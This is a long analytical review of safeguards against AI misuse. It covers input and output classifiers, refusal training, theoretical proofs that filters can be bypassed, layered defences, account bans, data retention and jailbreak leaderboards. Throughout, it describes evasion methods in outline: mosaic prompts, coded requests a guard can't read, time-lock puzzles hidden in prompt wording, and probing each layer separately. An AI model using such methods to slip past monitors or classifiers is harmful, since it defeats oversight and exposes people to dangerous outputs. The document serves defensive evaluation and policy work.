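In the same work, the institute's testers had to overcome both the model's refusal and the classifier to get a harmful answer, and they found the refusal much easier to overcome. A study that tests only the model, and stops once it complies, therefore measures only the weaker safeguard.

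### Models that run without a classifier

None of these repairs affects someone who runs an open-weight model on a private machine. The developer can publish a classifier alongside the weights, as Meta does with Llama Guard, but the user can choose not to run it, so Xin and colleagues' more reassuring figures don't apply.

How much this matters depends on what the freely available model can do. Brown and colleagues, in their 2025 study, define the extra help that an attacker gets from a guarded model as

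Δ(*T*) = *r*_attack(*T*) − *r*_weak(*T*)

where *T* is a set of harmful tasks, *r*_attack is the share the attacker completes by getting past the strong model's safeguards, and *r*_weak is the share that a weaker, unguarded model completes when asked directly. If the unguarded model already manages 80% of the tasks and a jailbreak of the guarded one manages 85%, the jailbreak has added five percentage points. The classifier may have failed badly without making much difference to the harm.

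Many standard safety tests are this undemanding. Brown and colleagues found that web searches and unguarded open-weight models were enough for most of the tasks in these tests, so they needed new questions. They generated 4,800 candidates, but only about 1% were hard enough, were refused by safety-trained models and had an answer that capable models agreed on.

Even those questions were hard only for small open-weight models. The researchers took the correct answers from three capable models that were willing to respond, and kept a question only if all three agreed. Two of the three, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3, are open-weight, so someone able to run either could have obtained the agreed answer to all 50 questions without encountering a classifier. Making a weapon takes far more than choosing the right option in a biology test, but the example shows that a provider's classifier can only withhold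 what people can't get elsewhere.

DeepSeek-V3 is too large for an ordinary home computer, so many people would use it through a company that hosts the weights and decides whether to add a filter. The added delay is a weak reason to leave one out, since Llama Guard took about 0.03 seconds per sample in Xin and colleagues' tests. Without a filter, customers get roughly what they would get from running the weights at home, though the host can still monitor their accounts.

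Some companies offer a chat service that runs an open-weight model behind an output filter. Suppose such a service withdraws every reply about a certain toxin, but the same model answers questions about it freely when downloaded. A newspaper that tests the service will report that the model refuses, and a researcher who tests the downloaded model will report that it complies. They can find out why their results differ by putting the same questions to both versions with the same system prompt and settings. If the downloaded model consistently answers and the service consistently doesn't, the refusals come from something the company has added around the model, and anyone with the weights can run the model without it.

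## The argument that safeguards above the model are brittle

Critics say the basic defect of outer safeguards such as filters is that they don't change what the model can do, so the protection lasts only as long as the safeguards work. A model can refuse a request on a company's website and comply with it on a private machine without those safeguards, even though its weights are the same in both places.

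The critics call such safeguards brittle, meaning that they hold up well against known attacks but fail suddenly against a new one. A weak safeguard, by contrast, lets through a fairly steady share of all attacks, so its owner knows what to expect. OpenAI's moderation service looked brittle in a small test by Xin and colleagues, where adapting an attack to the filter roughly tripled the attack's success rate. Testing only the ordinary attack would therefore have badly underestimated the risk from the adapted one.

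The argument for brittleness has five premises:

1. A safeguard above the model leaves the dangerous capability in the weights.
2. The guard is smaller than the model and recognises less.
3. The attacker can adapt after the defender has fixed the defence.
4. The defender has to close every gap, but the attacker needs only one.
5. Harmful and legitimate requests overlap, so the guard can't separate them cleanly.

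If all five hold, somebody will eventually find a request that the guard passes and the model answers in full.

### How far the premises hold

A classifier that blocks a reply about nerve agents does leave the capability in the model's weights, and the next reply to get past the classifier could be as detailed as the model can make it. Many secure systems also leave what they protect in place. Hospitals, for example, protect patients' records by controlling who can read them, not by deleting them. The remaining capability affects how much damage a failure could do, but has little effect on how likely a failure is. A bypass may not release the full capability either, because models often answer much less well when they have to work through a disguise.

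Guards are usually much smaller than the models behind them, because a very large guard would add delay and cost. *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Llama Guard 4, which has about 12 billion parameters, far fewer than GPT-5 or Gemini. However, recognising an answer is often easier than producing it. A guard that could never work out how to make a toxin may still recognise the instructions. This advantage disappears when the user and the model communicate in a code that the guard can't interpret, which is why so many bypasses rely on disguise. A provider can narrow the gap between guard and model by using a first stage that takes little compute to pick out the few exchanges that a larger guard needs to read, as Anthropic does.

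There is strong evidence that attackers gain an advantage by going second. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted attacks to each of 12 published defences and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although the papers introducing those defences had mostly reported attack success rates near zero.

A provider can change a deployed defence, though, unlike one fixed in a published paper. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) points out that companies can fix a problem by filtering prompts, without fully retraining the model. They can also ban accounts that keep probing for gaps. UK AISI's testers, who found universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's classifiers, used accounts exempt from bans. These measures work only if the provider notices the attack. A patch is unlikely to stop a jailbreak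 that its finder has kept private, and it can't remove answers an attacker has already obtained.

One gap is enough for an attacker who wants a single dangerous fact, but a longer project that requires dozens of answers takes a universal jailbreak or a supply of separate ones, and the attacker has to keep using them without losing the account. The premise is worrying because people can share a gap once they have found it, so the person who uses it doesn't need the skill to find it.

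The overlap between harmful and legitimate requests is a problem for any safeguard that judges requests one at a time. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) argues that a user can ask for permissible pieces of something harmful in separate conversations and then assemble them. The paper calls these requests mosaic prompts, and a rule about individual replies can't stop them.

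As Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge, however, the user has to know how the pieces fit together. For example, a model that prints the alphabet has supplied every letter of a bomb manual, but only someone who already has the manual could put them in order. The pieces are most useful to someone who knows the overall plan but lacks a few components. Some attackers fit that description, such as the group that divided its operation among many Claude Code sessions, but a complete novice does not.

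The overlap also varies by subject. Very few people have a legitimate reason to ask how to produce a nerve agent, so a provider can block such requests with a wide safety margin without disrupting much legitimate work. In cybersecurity, defenders ask many of the same questions as attackers, so a wide margin constantly interrupts defenders.

### Glukhov and colleagues on censoring outputs

The premises suggest that a safeguard above the model will probably fail eventually. Some researchers have tried to prove that it must. Three of these proofs rest on quite different assumptions, and none shows that every such safeguard will fail in practice.

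Glukhov and colleagues begin with replies that contain computer programs. Suppose a provider prohibits any program that deletes the user's files. Whether a program breaks this rule depends on what it does when it runs. Rice's theorem, from 1953, implies that no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it breaks a rule about behaviour, unless the rule permits all programs or prohibits them all.

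The proof makes the harmful behaviour depend on whether another program finishes. For any program *A*, we can write a second program that first runs *A* and then deletes the files if *A* finishes. A perfect checker for file deletion would therefore reveal whether *A* finishes. Alan Turing had already shown that no algorithm can determine this for every program, so a perfect checker can't exist.

Strictly speaking, the theorem applies to idealised machines with unlimited memory. Glukhov and colleagues say so, and they offer a second proof for replies of limited length. Let Σⁿ be the set of all strings of at most *n* tokens, and let *P* be the set of those that the provider permits. They make two main assumptions:

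- The model can apply any reversible transformation to its reply when a user asks it to.
- If a reply is prohibited, a coded version of it is prohibited too, provided that the user can decode it.

Now suppose that the provider permits some string *a* and prohibits another string *b*. Some reversible transformation turns *b* into *a*. A censor who sees *a*, and doesn't know which codes the user knows, can't rule out that it is really *b* in disguise. The censor must therefore prohibit *a*. The same reasoning applies to every other permitted string, so

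*P* = ∅ or *P* = Σⁿ

and the provider has to prohibit everything or permit everything.

The reasoning is valid, but it holds the censor to an extreme standard. A reply of "good morning" becomes suspect because the user and the model might have agreed that it means something else. To choose a code that turns one particular prohibited text into "good morning", the user would already need to have that text. An attacker without the text needs a general code, which they have to explain to the model and the model has to use accurately. Current models often can't do this without losing much of their ability.

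An exchange classifier can also read the explanation of the code. Glukhov and colleagues accept that their strict result doesn't cover safeguards that read the request and the reply together, or those that use the model's internal representations. They maintain that a safeguard that reads both request and reply would still face the problem of undecidable programs and be vulnerable to mosaic prompts. Their result remains a good argument against relying on an output classifier that reads only the reply. Anthropic abandoned that design after testers exploited much the same weakness.

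### Ball and colleagues on filters that run faster than the model

Ball, Gluch and colleagues turned the premise about the guard's size into a theorem in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025), an earlier version of their 2026 paper. The theorem concerns a filter that reads prompts, can't inspect the model's weights and runs significantly faster than the model. In lecture notes from MIT (2026), if the model takes *t* steps, the filter takes *t*^ε, where ε is a fixed number between 0 and 1. If ε is ½ and the model takes a million steps, the filter takes a thousand.

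The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, a way of locking a message so that opening it takes a known amount of computing. The classic version, which Ronald Rivest and colleagues introduced in 1996, is based on the function

*f*(*n*, *r*) = *r*^(2^*t*) mod *n*

where *n* is the product of two prime numbers and "mod *n*" means the remainder after division by *n*. Someone who doesn't know the primes has to square *r*, keep the remainder, square that, and so on, *t* times in all. Adding more computers doesn't help, because each squaring needs the result of the one before. At least, cryptographers assume that there is no quicker way, and the theorem depends on that assumption.

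The puzzle's maker knows the primes, *p* and *q*, and can take a shortcut by first reducing the exponent to its remainder after division by (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1). If *n* = 7 × 11 = 77, *r* = 2 and *t* = 10, the slow way takes ten squarings and ends at 16. The shortcut divides the exponent, 2¹⁰ = 1,024, by 6 × 10 = 60, which leaves a remainder of 4, and 2⁴ is also 16. With very large primes and a large *t*, the shortcut still takes little time, but the slow way can take as long as the maker likes.

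Ball and colleagues imagine an attacker who locks a harmful request in such a puzzle, so that the request looks like random digits. A language model normally uses random numbers to choose among likely words. The attacker uses the puzzle's digits instead, which produces an innocent-looking prompt with the puzzle hidden in its choice of words. The model that receives the prompt recovers the digits, solves the puzzle and answers the request. The filter doesn't have enough time to solve the puzzle, and it can't distinguish the prompt from an innocent one without doing so.

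The proof relies on a very unusual model, which Ball and colleagues construct to recover the hidden digits from the prompt and carry out whatever instruction it finds. They concede that this behaviour may be contrived. Their theorem shows that such models exist, but not that Claude or Gemini is one of them. Quanta Magazine goes further than the theorem in saying that the results should hold for any filter-based system.

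In the 2026 version, Ball and colleagues answer that a filter may come from someone outside the company who has no access to the model's internals. Such a filter has to work for every possible model, so a single counterexample defeats it. This is a strong argument against letting a regulator certify an unknown model based on a filter alone, and Ball and colleagues sensibly conclude that auditors should have access to the weights. The argument is much weaker when applied to a provider that trained the model itself and can inspect it.

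They also warn against dismissing contrived weaknesses. In 2016, an attacker stole over $60 million through a flaw in Ethereum smart contracts (programs that manage digital money) that had once seemed theoretical. The warning has some merit because attackers have already used simpler disguises that a model can interpret and its guard can't. But those cases show weaknesses in particular guards, and a provider can respond by making the guard larger or giving it more context. The theorem excludes that remedy by assuming that the guard stays much faster than the model.

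A second theorem covers filters that also read the reply, and holds even if the filter is more powerful than the model. Ball and colleagues define harm by a measure that neither the model nor the filter can compute. They have in mind replies whose consequences are hard to foresee, such as a complex business plan that subtly excludes certain clients. In the proof, discovering the harm means solving a puzzle that takes far longer than the model runs. This has little to do with an ordinary jailbreak, because a user who wants instructions has to be able to read them, and without a secret shortcut would face the same computation as the filter.

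### Vassilev on finite sets of guardrails

*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) makes the broadest of the three claims, that no finite set of guardrails is robust against every adversarial prompt. The proof adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that a finite set of mathematical rules can't prove every mathematical truth. Apostol Vassilev works at NIST, and *IEEE Security & Privacy* published the paper in May 2026.

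Let Γ be the set of prompts that a policy prohibits. This set is infinite if prompts can be any length, because adding harmless text to a prohibited prompt produces a longer one. For a prompt *x* in Γ and a number *n*, consider the statement

*T*: every program that outputs *x* is longer than *n* bits.

The proof then goes as follows:

1. Only finitely many programs have *n* bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. Since Γ is infinite, *T* is true for infinitely many prompts.
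2. Suppose that a reliable checker could verify a proof of *T* for one of these prompts. A program could then find such a prompt by going through all the prohibited prompts and all possible proofs until the checker accepted one, and output that prompt.
3. Most of this search program stays the same whatever *n* is. Writing down *n* itself takes only about log₂ *n* bits. If the fixed part takes 10,000 bits (an invented figure) and *n* is a million, the whole program takes about 10,020 bits.
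4. A program of 10,020 bits has now output *x*, although the checker has just verified that every program that does so is longer than a million bits. This is a contradiction, so for large *n* the checker can't verify *T* for any prompt.

This argument soundly shows that some truths about how long a program must be to print a prompt cannot be proved. But a guard has to determine whether the prompt is prohibited, which doesn't require knowing that length. The search program in the second step goes through the prohibited prompts one by one, so the proof assumes that an algorithm can identify them.

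Vassilev nevertheless concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy, which doesn't follow. Suppose a provider prohibits every prompt that contains the word "ransomware". There are infinitely many such prompts, and for some of them no checker can prove how long a program must be to print them, as the theorem requires. A one-line filter still blocks them all. People could ask for ransomware without using the word, but that would be a flaw in how the provider wrote the policy, not a result of incompleteness.

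For prompts of limited length, the theorem's proof has two cases, and in one of them *T* is false. Vassilev counts the checker's inability to prove *T* in that case as confirming the theorem, but a good checker should not be able to prove a false statement.

His conclusion may still be right for the policies that providers care about, and the paper's informal argument for it is more convincing than the proof. Language is ambiguous, so a question about how people break bank encryption could come from a historian, a cryptography student or a thief. A finite list of rules is unlikely to anticipate every way of exploiting that ambiguity. When NIST announced the proof in June 2026, it recommended constant testing, frequent updates and plans for limiting the damage when an attack succeeds, which is good advice whether or not the theorem supports it.

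### Why a bypass can exist and still be hard to find

Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, are more careful about what such proofs establish. They call a guard exact if it blocks every prohibited output and passes every permitted one. If a model can produce every possible string, an exact guard exists if and only if an algorithm can decide, for every string, whether the policy prohibits it. A policy that bans a list of phrases meets this condition. A policy about what programs do when they run generally doesn't, and when it doesn't, every guard makes infinitely many mistakes. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about guardrails that decide which programs an AI agent may run.

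A guard that makes infinitely many mistakes can still have a very low error rate. Amer and colleagues argue that, for any model, some finite set of strings accounts for more than 99.9% of what it writes. A guard that passes the permitted strings in that set and blocks everything else would never pass a prohibited string, and would wrongly block fewer than one reply in 1,000. Such a guard exists even for a policy that no algorithm can decide, although no general method can construct it.

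A perfect guard also exists whenever replies have a maximum length, because the prohibited replies then form a finite list. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible replies of exactly 100 tokens, so no provider could build the guard by writing out the list. In the same way, a bypass can exist without an attacker being able to find it.

A worst case from Glukhov and colleagues illustrates the difference. They imagine a service that can give only two replies. In principle, a user could treat one reply as 0 and the other as 1, and extract any text one bit at a time. At eight bits per character, a page of 3,000 characters would take 24,000 requests. The safeguard is imperfect in the sense of the theorem, but the provider would have thousands of chances to notice the extraction.

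The cost of a bypass matters because it determines the harm that a provider should expect. Amer and colleagues write this as a lower limit:

expected loss per use ≥ *α* *σ* *λ*

Here *α* is the chance that the user is an attacker, *σ* is the chance that the attacker then gets a prohibited output past the guard, and *λ* is the least damage that such an output would do. A proof that some bypass exists shows only that *σ* is above zero for at least one conceivable attacker, not how large it is. An attacker who keeps trying needs about ten attempts on average if *σ* is one in ten, but about a million if it is one in a million, and will probably lose the account before making that many.

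Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power and say explicitly that they were not studying how hard each defence is to break, so their results don't settle the cost of an attack either. But they don't accept that a defence is secure because breaking it takes a day on a cluster of processors, which many attackers could afford. Vassilev told NIST that the aim is a state in which "the cost of finding new exploits exceeds attackers' resources". A provider could reach that state without contradicting any theorem about the existence of bypasses.

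### Whether being above the model is the cause

Much of the argument for brittleness applies equally to safeguards inside the model. Attackers can adapt to refusal training and share the gaps they find in it. A model also has as much trouble as a classifier telling a security researcher from a thief. UK AISI's testers found the model's refusals much easier to overcome than the classifier.

Most of the proofs don't depend on the safeguard's position either. Rice's theorem limits any algorithm that judges what programs will do, including a language model deciding whether to write one. Vassilev explicitly includes alignment training among his guardrails. Only Ball and colleagues' argument depends on the guard being outside the model. They conclude that safety can't come from external filters alone and that an AI system's intelligence can't be separated from its judgment. But they prove only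 that some outer filters fail, and the evidence so far is mixed on whether judgment trained into the model would do any better.

Refusal training is the usual inner safeguard, and anyone who can train the model further can easily undo it. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft researchers crack AI guardrails with a single prompt*, the researchers found that training with one unlabelled prompt could be enough to shift a model's safety behaviour, but stressed that they were not calling today's systems ineffective.

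Other methods, such as Circuit Breakers, change the internal representations from which the model produces harmful text. Nasr and colleagues tested 12 defences, including Circuit Breakers, two others that developers train into the weights, and some that only add text to the prompt. None of the 12 proved robust. Because the tests differed between defences, the figures can't show whether the inner or the outer ones did better. They do show that training a defence into the weights isn't enough to stop an adaptive attack.

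Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is the inner safeguard that most directly answers the brittleness argument. A jailbreak can't extract knowledge the model never acquired, and fine-tuning that removes a refusal doesn't supply it. *Deep Ignorance (2025)* claims that filtering the data builds tamper-resistant safeguards into open-weight models. If so, it protects against people who hold the weights, which no filter above the model can do.

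This approach requires the developer to choose what to leave out before training, and the developer can't easily change that decision once the model is finished. Quanta Magazine calls the strategy challenging at best, because modern models train on nearly the whole internet. It also withholds the knowledge from everyone, including researchers who would use it to develop a treatment. A user who finds the missing documents elsewhere can still paste them into the prompt. The method probably works best for specialised facts, such as the details of a particular pathogen. It is much less promising for cyberattacks, which depend on general programming skill that developers want the model to have.

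A safeguard outside the model can also be completely reliable if its task is easier. Amer and colleagues show this for a monitor that watches a program as it runs. The rule it enforces has to name particular actions, such as sending an email or deleting a file, and the monitor has to observe every action and be able to stop it. The monitor doesn't need to predict whether the program will ever delete a file, because it can block the deletion when the program attempts it.

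Monitoring actions helps with AI agents, which do much of their harm through actions, but it helps less with a chatbot. Sending the user a recipe for a toxin is the same action as sending a recipe for soup, so the monitor would have to judge the text and would face the same difficulty as any classifier.

Linear probes are a borderline case because they count as safeguards above the model but read its activations. A probe therefore benefits from the processing of a much larger model, which weakens the premise that the guard recognises less than the model does. Probes also fall outside Ball and colleagues' first theorem, which applies only to filters without access to the model's internals. If a model did solve a puzzle that hid a harmful request, the request would presumably leave some trace in the model's activations, and a probe that kept reading them might detect it.

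Access to the activations doesn't guarantee good results, though. On harmful requests rewritten as narratives, Google's preferred probe missed twice as many as a full language model did. Amer and colleagues caution that a probe's successes are evidence about particular systems, not a general guarantee. If the model processes a disguised request much as it would an innocent one, the activations may also contain no sign of harm for the probe to find.

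## Combining safeguards: when several weak layers add up

A safeguard that misses some attacks can still be worth running if another one catches what it misses. This is the reasoning behind defence in depth. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a provider receives 100,000 harmful requests. The input classifier misses 10% of them, so 10,000 reach the model. The model answers 10% of those, which produces 1,000 harmful answers. The output classifier misses 5% of these answers, so 50 reach a user. Together the three layers let through 0.05% of the requests, while the best single layer misses 5% of what it receives.

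The calculation assumes that the layers fail independently, so the model is as likely to refuse a request that fooled the classifier as any other harmful request. If the model instead answers 80% of the requests that fooled the classifier, it gives 8,000 harmful answers, and 400 of them reach a user, or 0.4% of all attacks. Without refusal training, 500 would reach a user, so refusal training stops one in five of the attacks that reach the model rather than the nine in ten it seemed to stop.

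Testing the model alone wouldn't expose the problem. If the model also answers 2,000 of the 90,000 requests that the classifier catches, the model's overall miss rate is still 10%. The Frontier Model Forum reports that developers test safeguards individually and together, partly because parts that work on their own can fail when combined.

Extra layers also add false positives, so even a layer that catches few attacks can frustrate many users. If each of three layers wrongly blocks 1% of harmless requests, and their mistakes are independent, together they block almost 3% of those requests.

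### Why safeguards miss the same requests

Safeguards built by one company tend to share weaknesses. If two classifiers learn from examples generated from the same written rules, any kind of request the rules omit will be missing from both sets of examples. If both classifiers began as versions of the same language model, a disguised request that one can't interpret will probably get past the other too. Attackers make these shared failures more common by reusing whatever has already worked, rather than sending a random sample of harmful requests.

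Figures for GPT-5.6, a family of models that OpenAI released in July 2026, suggest how large the overlap can be. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a monitor in which fast classifiers pick out content about biology or cybersecurity and a reasoning model decides whether to block it. OpenAI tested this monitor on difficult cases and reported how many it caught from the prompt, from the reply, and overall. The table shows how many it missed, assuming that the overall figure counts a case as caught if the monitor flagged either the prompt or the reply.

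| Subject | Missed in the prompt | Missed in the reply | Would miss both if independent | Missed overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 12.3% | 10.3% | 1.3% | 5.2% |
| Cybersecurity | 25.1% | 20.2% | 5.1% | 19.4% |

In both subjects the monitor missed about four times as many cases as two independent checks would have. For cybersecurity, checking the prompt as well as the reply added less than one percentage point to the share of cases caught. This is unsurprising, since the same monitor did both checks, but it means that OpenAI gets much less protection than two independent layers would provide.

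Using different kinds of safeguard should reduce the overlap in the attacks they miss. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6's refusals on biology separately from its classifiers for this reason. Anthropic gets the same benefit from pairing a linear probe with an exchange classifier.

An exchange classifier reads the reply in the context of the user's message, but that message may include text that has already got past the input classifier. McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026), in *STACK*, a study led by the research group FAR.AI, avoided this in their own test system by using output classifiers that read only the reply. Anthropic's testers found serious jailbreaks at a lower rate after the company moved to an exchange classifier, so for that system the added context was probably worth more than keeping the output check separate from the user's message.

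### Hiding which layer blocked a request

Layers also give less protection if a refusal reveals which of them caused it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two independent layers each let through one try in 100. An attacker who sees only whether an answer came back will succeed about once in 10,000 tries. If the attacker can test each layer alone, they need about 100 tries for each, or 200 in all. With three such layers, they would need about a million tries in the first case and 300 in the second.

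McKenzie and colleagues tested a set of filters against two kinds of attack. A standard attack succeeded on 0% of clearly harmful requests, but a layered attack succeeded in 71% of cases, and in 33% when the attackers had prepared without access to the filters. The filters were small open-weight models, so a commercial system might do better. But the researchers also let the filters refuse 15% of harmless requests, a rate too high for most products.

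They advise providers to make refusals look alike whichever layer is responsible, perhaps by having the guarded model write the refusal when a classifier blocks a request. The time a refusal takes can also reveal which layer was responsible, so the remaining layers should still process a request after one layer flags it. This should add little to the total computation as long as the provider blocks only a small share of its traffic. At the time of the study, Claude Opus 4's API disclosed which component had blocked a request, and an attacker could infer it for GPT-5.

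Uniform refusals are less useful against someone who practises on a similar system elsewhere. McKenzie and colleagues therefore recommend that providers not release their guard models, or closely related ones, as downloads or separate moderation services. They also suggest building guards from private training data, or from a base model that outsiders can't obtain.

But ordinary users have good reasons to want more information about refusals. When a user asked for help developing frontier language models, the safeguards Anthropic launched with Fable 5 could make the model less effective without notifying the user. Willison described a huge outcry, and Anthropic apologised. The company told Fortune (2026) that it would now visibly send flagged requests to an older model and give API users a reason.

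A programmer whose harmless request fails needs to know whether to reword it, report a mistake or use another model. Giving programmers this information also gives some of it to attackers. How much that helps attackers depends partly on how many tries the provider allows.

### Monitoring accounts and banning users

If a provider closes an account after 20 blocked requests (another invented figure), an attacker who needs 10,000 tries will use up about 500 accounts, while one who needs 200 will use up about ten. Hiding the layers and banning accounts therefore reinforce each other.

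OpenAI has several responses short of a ban. When an account reaches a set level of biological, chemical or cybersecurity risk, OpenAI may review it with automated tools and sometimes by hand. It can then block more of the account's requests, remove access to the most sensitive capabilities, ask the user to apply for verified access, or suspend the account. A business that serves many people through the API can attach an identifier to each person's requests, so OpenAI can act against one person without cutting off the rest.

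Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Its automated safeguards and investigators had found these accounts. It then updated its classifiers and extended its probes to cover behaviour seen in them. So monitoring finds misuse and improves the other layers, but a count of bans can't show how much misuse went unnoticed or how many banned users returned under another name.

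Innocent people can lose their accounts too. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, some of them in biology. According to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*, one scientist asked for help with a grant proposal to modify the chikungunya virus. Such work can have legitimate purposes, and Anthropic could not determine whether the researchers meant harm. It banned them because they combined sensitive research with attempts to hide where they were and what they were doing.

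Concealment seems a reasonable basis for a ban, since it is better evidence than a single alarming question. But one of the researchers had reportedly reached Claude from an unsupported region with an automatically generated account, and could presumably do so again after a ban.

### Keeping conversations for investigation

A provider can't connect suspicious requests made on different days if it deletes each one immediately. From June 2026, Anthropic kept prompts to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and their replies, for 30 days. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives espionage and data extortion as examples of misuse that may be visible only across many requests. Staff can't read the stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open them in limited circumstances, such as after an automated flag, and a tamper-proof log records each access.

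The rule made little difference to consumers, whose conversations Anthropic already stored. It mattered to organisations with zero data retention, an arrangement under which the provider keeps no prompts or replies. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* noted that the rule overrode existing zero-retention agreements. Willing (2026) reported in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that banks, healthcare providers and law firms had been unable to adopt the models, and that Microsoft had restricted their use internally.

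In August, OpenAI previewed an alternative in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). Conversations stay on the customer's own infrastructure, or on OpenAI's, encrypted with keys the customer controls. Automated tools look for patterns across related interactions and send OpenAI a signal giving the type of risk. OpenAI's staff can't see a conversation even after it is flagged, but the customer can choose to share it, for example to appeal.

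Anthropic announced a similar design in September. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that customers can store the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts and that they receive the flags for review. This should work well when a thief is using a bank's stolen credentials, because the bank will want to stop the thief. It looks weaker if the customer itself is misusing the model.

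Anthropic planned to introduce the system in phases from the autumn and to let eligible customers use Fable 5 and 5.1 with zero retention until the system was ready. In the same announcement, it argued that checking each interaction separately and then discarding the data is not enough to detect the most sophisticated misuse. It has therefore accepted a temporary gap in its monitoring to keep these customers.

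The 2025 attack through Claude Code and simulations by Brown, Bhargav and colleagues suggest that linking stored conversations helps, but neither shows how often a 30-day record changes the outcome on a live service.

### Repairing a safeguard after a report

Records and outside reports let a provider retrain its safeguards against a particular jailbreak. Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards in June 2026, and by the end of the month Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. Working that quickly meant more false alarms for users during routine programming.

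OpenAI repaired its safeguards against a more capable jailbreak before releasing GPT-5.6. It had used over 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, and it tested the best one on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking switched off, the jailbroken model solved 83.0% of the tasks, close to the 83.6% it solved normally. With OpenAI's initial safeguards on, the jailbroken model solved 10.0%, and after the repair it solved none.

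Both results concern a known attack, which is the easiest kind to fix. UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of its testing of GPT-5.6, often within hours. However, its testers could see the monitor's reasoning and the classifiers' verdicts, which real attackers can't. OpenAI worked to block each jailbreak, but UK AISI expects further testing to find similar ones.

If the company learns of a jailbreak and repairs the flaw, the jailbreak is useful for weeks instead of indefinitely. To improve its chances of finding out, Anthropic said it was creating a HackerOne programme for possible cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 and a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock.

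### Sending blocked requests to a weaker model

A false positive does less damage if the user still gets an answer from another model, so the provider can block more freely. Anthropic relied heavily on this when it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) argues that the alternative was to delay the model's general release by weeks or months.

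In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules with advice from experts and retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, the new version sent about 85% fewer biology requests to the weaker model. People asking about symptoms or laboratory results should now usually get an answer from Fable 5, while questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Claude Opus 5. The 85% includes requests that were rerouted correctly as well as those rerouted by mistake, so it doesn't measure the fall in false positives. Anthropic says it checked that the classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use requests, but doesn't give a catch rate with that claim.

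Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports a 60% fall in false positives for cybersecurity. It attributes part of this fall to a change in what the model may do, since users can now have Fable 5.1 look for software vulnerabilities, though not develop ways to exploit them. That part of the fall is not evidence that the classifier got better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

OpenAI reports that the cybersecurity safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable model in its family, block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on earlier models. It leaves switching models to the user, who can easily retry a request on a less capable model in ChatGPT or in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool.

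Switching models limits the harm only if the weaker model can't give the dangerous help. Anthropic justifies the switch by saying that Opus 5 lacks Fable 5's biological capability. At launch, though, the weaker model was Opus 4.8. Providers will keep replacing their weaker models with better ones, and they have to reassess what the model can do each time.

### Verified access for professionals

A model that routes every question about viruses to a weaker model is of little use to a virologist. Providers can make exceptions for people whose identity and work they have checked. OpenAI has programmes that give security professionals and life-science organisations access to some capabilities it withholds from the public. It still monitors these users and blocks the most dangerous kinds of help. Anthropic gives selected partners access to Mythos 5. It has also begun enrolling life-science professionals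 in an access programme for models of that class, in partnership with the US government.

Verification can also improve the safeguards for everyone else. Professionals ask many of the harmless questions that look most like attacks. Once verified professionals have separate access, a provider can be strict with those questions from other users and interrupt fewer people who have a good reason to ask them.

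The burden falls on legitimate users who haven't been admitted. Anthropic said that biology and chemistry researchers would still be limited to Opus models for now, even under its expanded support for scientists. Applicants for OpenAI's biology programme need backing from an eligible organisation, which may be difficult for an independent researcher to get. OpenAI is also restricting access in places it considers high-risk, regardless of the applicant's merits.

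An identity check shows who someone is much more reliably than what they intend. The people Anthropic banned over biology included working researchers, and some requests came through a platform that served many scientists. Verified accounts are also worth stealing. Anthropic has seen thieves use enterprise customers' credentials, and OpenAI requires individual members of its cybersecurity programme to turn on stronger account protection to keep access to its most capable models.

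## How well deployed systems hold up in tests

In July 2026, researchers tried 1,500 combinations of jailbreak techniques on GPT-5.6 Sol and found no universal jailbreak. UK AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every round of its own testing of GPT-5.6. The two groups used different methods and had different information, so their results don't contradict each other. But anyone who saw only one of the results could badly misjudge the system.

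### FAR.AI's leaderboard

The 1,500 combinations come from FAR.AI, which also led the *STACK* study. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) compared the flagship models of four companies on 360 requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. Half were plainly harmful. The other half asked for technical details without stating any bad intent, and specialists checked that these had little legitimate use.

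The researchers collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from papers, public code and online forums. These can be combined in over 100 million ways. They drew 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced tester put together another 500. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it obtained the prohibited help for at least 54 of the 72 requests in a domain (75%).

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates how much an attacker would spend on API fees to find one universal jailbreak by random search. The estimate is above $14,000 for the two models on which none was found.

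| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | In 500 chosen by the tester | Total | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | 448 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | 249 | $278 |
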